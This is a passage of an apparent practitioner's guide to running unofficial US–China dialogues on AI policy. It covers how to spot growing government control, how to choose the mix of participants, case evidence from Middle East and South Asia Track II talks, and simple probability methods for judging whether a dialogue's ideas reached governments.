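- **Calendar.** Note who asks for a postponement and why. The nuclear round of February 2015 had been due the previous November, but the Chinese host moved it because it apparently clashed with preparations for a summit. One such request is ordinary, but several suggest that officials' diaries now control the dialogue.
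- **Agenda and report.** Note any request from a government office to see the agenda, drop a subject or approve the text. A funder's request counts too.
- **Disagreement within a delegation.** If members of one side used to contradict one another and have stopped, they may have received instructions. They may also just be tired of the argument, so it is worth asking one of them privately.

Falling rank can be a sign that a dialogue is losing the support that kept it going, rather than becoming more independent. This happened when China sent more junior people to Hawaii in 2019.

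### What a convener can do

The mildest response is to hold separate sessions, with the officials joining only at the end. Small groups may be enough, since Santoro and Gromoll found that Chinese participants spoke more freely in breakout sessions and tabletop exercises. But officials know the earlier session took place and may ask their own citizens what happened. The convener should agree on one summary with the experts before the officials arrive, so that nobody has to improvise an answer.

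If officials now attend every round, the convener should call the meeting Track 1.5. The nuclear dialogue's organizers opened each round by saying that participants spoke in a private capacity. That was honest about how people spoke, but a new guest also needs to know who will be listening. Otherwise, he may accept an invitation to a Track II meeting and find a colonel from his own army at the table. The convener can write to everyone, including funders, with the number of officials expected from each side. Some people may drop out, which is better than sitting through the meeting in silence.

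Handing a subject over to the official talks makes sense when experts have discussed it enough and officials need to make a decision. It works only if the official side wants to discuss it. In 2010 Washington saved its detailed nuclear briefing for an official meeting that China never agreed to hold. A convener can avoid losing a subject this way by offering the officials a short paper and a briefing, and keeping the subject on the unofficial agenda until they have met on it. The back-to-back meetings that the Indonesians suggested would let the experts hear what happened to their ideas.

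The last option is to keep a second group without officials. When the nuclear dialogue was failing in autumn 2019, academics from both countries still met in Beijing. A second group needs its own money and someone to brief policymakers. Kraft thought some of the Southeast Asian institutes might have to do more work outside their network to keep their credibility. The same can apply to a think tank whose main dialogue has filled with officials.

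These options can be combined, and which ones to use depends on what has gone wrong. If younger participants have gone quiet, separate sessions may be enough. If a government now pays for everything and clears the report, rearranging the meeting won't help, and the convener needs to either call it Track 1.5 or set up a second group. The two co-hosts will find it easier to agree on rules before the first official asks to come. They can write down how many serving officials each side may bring, who must agree to more, and what happens to the independent group if the number rises. Without such a rule, a convener who turns away a vice minister's deputy will seem to be insulting him personally.

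## Choosing the mix and checking what reached governments

A convener should decide what a meeting is for before choosing guests, because someone who suits one purpose can be a poor choice for another. The table gives a suggested mix for six seats on each side for three common purposes. The numbers are rough judgements, and it is reasonable to depart from them for an unusually good candidate.

| Purpose | Retired officials | Government advisers | Independent experts | Serving officials |
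|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing an idea that governments cannot yet own | 3 | 2 | 1 | None in the room, but the convener briefs some before and after |
| Solving a technical problem | 1 | 1 | 4 | None until there are options to compare |
| Keeping contact while official talks are frozen | 3 | 1 | 2 | None, or one observer from each side |

### Testing an idea

Suppose some officials in Washington and Beijing would like each country's specialists to observe the other's tests of AI models for dangerous abilities, but neither government can propose this yet. Retired officials can usually say which office would block the idea, and advisers can judge whether it has any support at home. Experts can point out practical flaws, such as that observers would learn nothing without access to the model. The American delegation of October 2025, half of them retired officials, came fairly close to this mix,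 though it had no confirmed adviser.

The Jerusalem Old City Initiative shows why distance from government can be useful. Senior Canadian diplomats near the end of their careers started it in about 2004 to work out with Israelis and Palestinians how to run and police the walled Old City after a peace agreement. In 2009 American officials encouraged them to publish their proposals. One organizer told Carson, for *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process* (2012), that the Americans liked the ideas but "did not want our ideas to be their ideas". Publication let the US government respond to the proposals without having made them. That distance would have been harder to keep if State Department officials had sat in the meetings for five years.

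The Canadian organizers also worried that they would seem to be telling the Americans what to do. When they presented the work in Washington, they spoke only briefly and then handed over to a panel of eight Israelis, Palestinians and Americans. For an AI proposal, one American and one Chinese participant could brief officials together in each capital, if the Chinese participant can get permission.

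### Solving a technical problem

Some meetings have to solve a practical problem, such as how a country could show its rival that a system failure was accidental. Most seats at these meetings should go to people who have investigated such failures. One retired official can rule out solutions that no government would accept, and one adviser can explain the result to a ministry.

The diplomats behind the Jerusalem initiative didn't know enough about security, so they brought in specialists from the Canadian armed forces and federal police. They found no real experts on how two governments might share the running of the Old City, so they paid Israelis and Palestinians to write studies of holy sites, dispute settlement and the local economy. The organizer told Carson that writing freed people from having to posture, even to "the people sitting next to them". Some who had been suspicious or indifferent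 began to see the logic of the plan as they wrote about it. An AI convener could ask one American and one Chinese engineer to each write three pages on how they would investigate the same invented accident.

Technical results are hard to pass on to governments. Carson describes another project, started by a German foundation, on what an international force would do if Israelis and Palestinians made peace. The group considered three possible roles for the force in each of three phases and had eight questions to answer for each combination, or 72 answers in all. The facilitator realized that officials would not understand this grid just by reading it, so a senior Israeli, a senior Palestinian and a German general went with the facilitator to explain it to officials in the United States, and they held similar meetings in Europe. This is a good reason to include a retired official in a technical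 meeting, since he can explain the discussion much better if he heard it.

### Keeping contact during a freeze

Official US–China talks on AI have resumed, so a convener may not need the mix suited to a freeze, but the talks could stop again. In a freeze, the aim is for participants to still know each other when officials return. That favours retired officials from both American parties and several Chinese institutions, and experts young enough to hold office later. An official observer can help, but the meeting shouldn't depend on one, because officials are likely to be the first to stay away.

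Well-connected people become harder to bring together when official talks fail. Çuhadar and Dayton's list of Israeli–Palestinian projects includes 32 for professionals and policymakers between the Oslo Accord and the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000, but only 10 from then until 2004. The later period was shorter, but the yearly rate still dropped by nearly half. The number of projects for ordinary citizens rose from 11 to 14. RAND's summary of Kaye's (2007) *Talking to the Enemy*, which compares unofficial security talks in the Middle East and South Asia, describes the same problem, that unofficial channels may be hardest to open when people need them most.

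The Jerusalem initiative had this problem at the first meeting of its security group, in Durham, England. A crisis had broken out, and the Palestinians could not travel and the Israelis were unwilling to, so the organizers met with a single Israeli. They then started commissioning papers, which people could write at home. A convener whose Chinese guests have lost their permission to travel could also use papers to keep a dialogue going for a year.

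Papers written while negotiations are frozen may also be useful later. Anderson (2009), in *What is the Future of Track II Diplomacy in the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict?*, interviewed Israeli and Palestinian veterans of unofficial talks. One described a "delay mechanism", in which a document has no effect until negotiations restart and governments find they have prepared nothing. Another thought talks meant to produce documents are usually a waste of time. The Jerusalem organizer's memory of the 2000 Camp David summit supports the first view. The organizer recalled that the Israeli delegation admitted it did not have a single position paper on Jerusalem when it heard the subject would come up.

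### A numerical comparison of candidates

A convener with one seat left can compare candidates by estimating two chances and multiplying them. The first is the chance that the candidate has a frank exchange, in which both people go beyond their governments' published positions. The second is the chance that what the candidate learns in that exchange reaches a decision-maker. Both estimates are assumptions, since nobody has measured these chances.

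In the table, "own contacts" means the candidate has to find a listener himself. "Arranged briefing" means the convener books a meeting for him with a serving official at home. The table assumes a 0.7 chance that this meeting takes place and a 0.9 chance that the official then passes the message on, so the chance that both happen is 0.63. The last column is for a candidate who uses both routes, assuming that failure on one doesn't affect the other.

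| Candidate | Own contacts | Arranged briefing | Both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government adviser | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.3 × 0.63 = 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Recently retired official | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.63 = 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Long-retired official | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.8 × 0.63 = 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Independent expert | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.63 = 0.57 | 0.60 |

The recently retired official does best when participants rely only on their own contacts. The adviser can reach almost anyone but seldom has a frank conversation to report. He overtakes the retired official once his chance of a frank exchange passes about 0.47 (0.42 ÷ 0.9), which is plausible for an adviser who has attended five rounds and usually has dinner with the same Chinese colleague. So the ranking of the two depends on a probability that the convener can only guess but can help raise.

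The expert scores lowest alone and highest with an arranged briefing, at 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.57. This beats the retired official's own contacts only if the chance of getting the appointment is above about 0.52, so an official's vague promise to "try to find time" may not be enough. It is also unfair to give only the expert an appointment. When everyone has one, the expert and the recently retired official score the same, and the long-retired official scores slightly lower. The convener can then choose among the three by their knowledge of the subject.

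Participants can also divide the work. If a recently retired official listens to the expert's conversation and reports it back home, the expert's candour (0.9) combines with the official's access (0.6) for a product of 0.54, which is higher than either reaches alone with their own contacts. This is a reason to consider a delegation as a whole before ranking its members individually.

The model treats the two chances as unrelated, but people close to a government are often guarded because their remarks will get back to it. It also counts every message equally, though an adviser's short report may matter more than an expert's long one, and a message that passes through two people can lose the detail that made it useful. The model leaves out a guest's effect on how freely everyone else speaks, and whether the decision-maker who receives a message cares about it.

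### Do well-connected participants explain success?

Most research on what happens to ideas from unofficial talks is about talks in the Middle East and South Asia. Its findings are hard to interpret because governments that already want something from the talks are more likely to let well-connected people attend and to listen to them afterwards. That interest may explain both a dialogue's impressive guests and its good result.

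Çuhadar and Dayton sorted their 79 projects, held between 1992 and 2004, by aim, period and type of participant. They also interviewed 19 organizers and ran two workshops, with ten practitioners who worked with ordinary citizens and ten who worked with elites. The organizers' favourite way of reaching governments was to choose the right participants, but most had only vague ideas about how those participants would change anything and showed little interest in how official decisions were made. They also disagreed about who the right participants were. One would have invited only elites, another preferred technical experts with political connections, and a third wanted journalists.

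An earlier study by Çuhadar, of talks about water and Jerusalem, found that influential participants were not enough. Ideas affected negotiations when people also met with the official mediators, worked closely with particular negotiators or joined the official talks as advisers, and when the official team was open to outside ideas. One Israeli organization, for example, lobbied the American mediators before and during Camp David, and the mediators tried some of its ideas in the negotiations. A convener who can't attract famous guests can still arrange some of these steps.

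The 79 projects can't show how much the participants' ties mattered, because projects for elites had different aims from those for ordinary citizens. Of the 51 elite projects, 38 tried to produce ideas for an agreement or some other joint product, compared with 1 of the 28 for ordinary citizens. Most of the elite projects also took place while governments were negotiating and officials were looking for ideas, so they could look more effective even if their members' contacts added nothing. Nearly half the organizers also complained that the same people, already in favour of peace, kept turning up.

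The Jerusalem initiative allows a closer comparison, because its two delegations discussed the same subject with the same organizers. The Israelis were mostly former senior officials, negotiators, lawyers and academics. They argued freely, but the organizer never knew how high their reports went. The Palestinian participants had been approved by the Palestinian Authority and kept closer to official positions. The organizer was confident that their leaders heard everything. The numerical comparison showed the same tradeoff between candour and access. In the project on an international force, participants who still held office mostly watched.

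The comparison does not prove that the Palestinians' ties got the message through to the Authority. The Authority may have approved people because it already wanted to follow the subject. If so, it would probably have found another way to hear about it. Carson also spoke to only one organizer from each project, and organizers have an interest in believing that their message got through. Her supervisor, Peter Jones, runs unofficial talks himself.

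The initiative's leaders met American officials every year during George W. Bush's presidency, but got little interest until around the Annapolis peace conference of 2007. Barack Obama's transition team later asked to see the work. The same former diplomats led the initiative throughout, and their contacts probably got them meetings in both periods, but American officials needed ideas about Jerusalem only in the second. The proposals were also more developed by then, so need may not fully explain the change.

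Unofficial talks influenced governments in both regions Kaye studied. According to RAND, the Middle East had about 100 unofficial events during the 1990s, with some 750 participants, about 200 of them from the armed forces. Ideas from the talks influenced parts of the peace treaty between Israel and Jordan, and senior Iranian advisers gave speeches that used the same vocabulary. The influence was greater in South Asia, where India and Pakistan officially adopted several measures first discussed unofficially, including advance notice of ballistic missile tests and military exercises.

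Kaye attributes the difference to conditions in the two regions. People in South Asia were generally more willing to support reconciliation, and its governments mostly recognized one another, while many Arab governments had no relations with Israel. She thinks South Asia's stronger democratic tradition may have helped too. None of these conditions depends on who attended, and organizers in both regions invited many officers and other members of the elite. But RAND's summary has no figures on how close the participants in each region were to decision-makers, so differences in access could also have played a part.

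Kaye's definition of Track II also limits what her work can show about access. *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (Kaye 2005), an earlier paper on the same regions, counts only policy dialogues whose participants have some access to official policymaking. This excludes talks among people with no official contacts, so there is nothing to compare the others with. Kaye does say that retired officers' links to current policymakers "may be tenuous". Comparing retired and serving officers within the dialogues she studied would be more useful to conveners than comparing the regions.

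A larger set of cases does not solve this. Tobias Böhmelt's statistical study in the *Journal of Peace Research* (2010) examines how effective different tracks are when outsiders intervene in a conflict. He classes both Track II and Track 1.5 as unofficial intervention, as Carson notes, so a convener can't use a comparison between official and unofficial intervention to decide whether to invite a serving colonel or a professor. Official and unofficial mediators may also take on different conflicts. Foreign ministers may step in when the parties are ready to settle, and private groups when nobody else will. US–China dialogues on AI differ from these conflicts because they usually have no mediator and no war to end.

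The missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. A convener who runs several similar meetings a year could choose at random which ones include an adviser, then compare the briefings that follow. Even ten meetings would be too few to settle the question, but the random choice would remove the suspicion that advisers came only when their governments were already interested.

### Checking what reached a government

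Checking is much easier if the convener starts before the meeting by recording each government's current published position on the subject, with the date and exact wording, and listing the ideas the dialogue will discuss. Without this record, an idea that officials already held may later look like a result of the dialogue. Çuhadar and Dayton asked organizers how they knew whether they had succeeded, what they had in place to monitor the effects, and what had got in the way. A convener could answer the first two questions in writing before the meeting, when he has no result to defend.

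For each briefing, the convener needs the date, the office, the rank of the most senior person who came, and anything the office asked for afterwards. In 2025, for example, a delegation from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences gave an embassy briefing. An embassy is a sensible place for this because its diplomats report to their capital, but the briefing itself shows only that some of them listened. The delegation would also need to ask which section of the embassy came and whether anyone there wrote a report. A request for more is better evidence than a polite meeting, so the Obama team's request to see the Jerusalem papers is better evidence than the yearly meetings of the Bush period.

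About six weeks after sharing the results, the convener can ask each office what it used, what it already knew and what it rejected. Officials may call a briefing "very useful" out of kindness, so an answer that mentions a particular page or proposal is much more informative. On the Chinese side, the co-host usually has to ask. He may know which department received the summary but not whether anybody read it, so the convener should record receipt and reading separately. Because the record might leak, it should list ideas without the names of the people who proposed them.

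**Ideas that reappear in official texts.** Here the convener compares later speeches, agreements and policy papers with the list made before the meeting, in both languages. Common phrases prove little. Suppose the convener starts with a 20 per cent chance that the dialogue influenced a new joint text, which then says that humans must control AI in weapons. Biden and Xi had already agreed to something similar for nuclear decisions in 2024, so such a sentence could easily appear anyway. If its chance of appearing is 80 per cent with the dialogue's influence and 50 per cent without it, finding it raises the 20 per cent only to 29 per cent:

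(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.16 ÷ 0.56 = 0.29

An unusual detail is much stronger evidence. For example, the text might give governments 72 hours to report an AI accident, under the same four headings the dialogue proposed. If the chance of this is 40 per cent with the dialogue's influence and 2 per cent without it, the same calculation gives an 83 per cent chance that the dialogue influenced the text (0.08 ÷ 0.096). These percentages are also assumptions, but the example shows why at least one proposal should contain something specific enough to recognize later.

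**Other explanations.** Even a close match can have several causes, and each needs its own check:

- The government may have had the idea first. A search of its older texts may settle this, though not if the idea was secret.
- A participant may have brought the idea from his own ministry. The convener can ask him privately where he first heard it.
- Officials and participants may both have copied something older. India and Pakistan could have taken advance notice of missile tests from a 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, with no help from unofficial talks.
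- Another dialogue may have briefed the same office. Çuhadar and Dayton found that organizers were often only vaguely aware of each other's projects, so it is worth asking the office who else has been to see it.

Sometimes the source of a government's idea can't be established. Carson reports that Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister until early 2009, appeared to use the Jerusalem initiative's material in negotiations, but nobody could prove the source. Three years earlier, one of Anderson's interviewees had told him that neither side had accepted the proposals. Both accounts may be right, since a leader can borrow an idea without accepting the whole plan. In a case like this, the accurate entry is "possible", with the reasons for and against.

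An official may also have good reasons to hide where an idea came from, especially if it came from talks with a rival, so a ministry's silence is weak evidence that no ideas reached it. Because officials may not use a document until years later, the convener can have the check repeated after a year and again after each official session on the subject. Each check should cover every idea on the original list, including the ones that went nowhere. One idea appearing in an agreement is stronger evidence of influence if the dialogue proposed three ideas than if it proposed sixty. Preferably, the checker should be someone who neither ran the dialogue nor hopes to join the next one.
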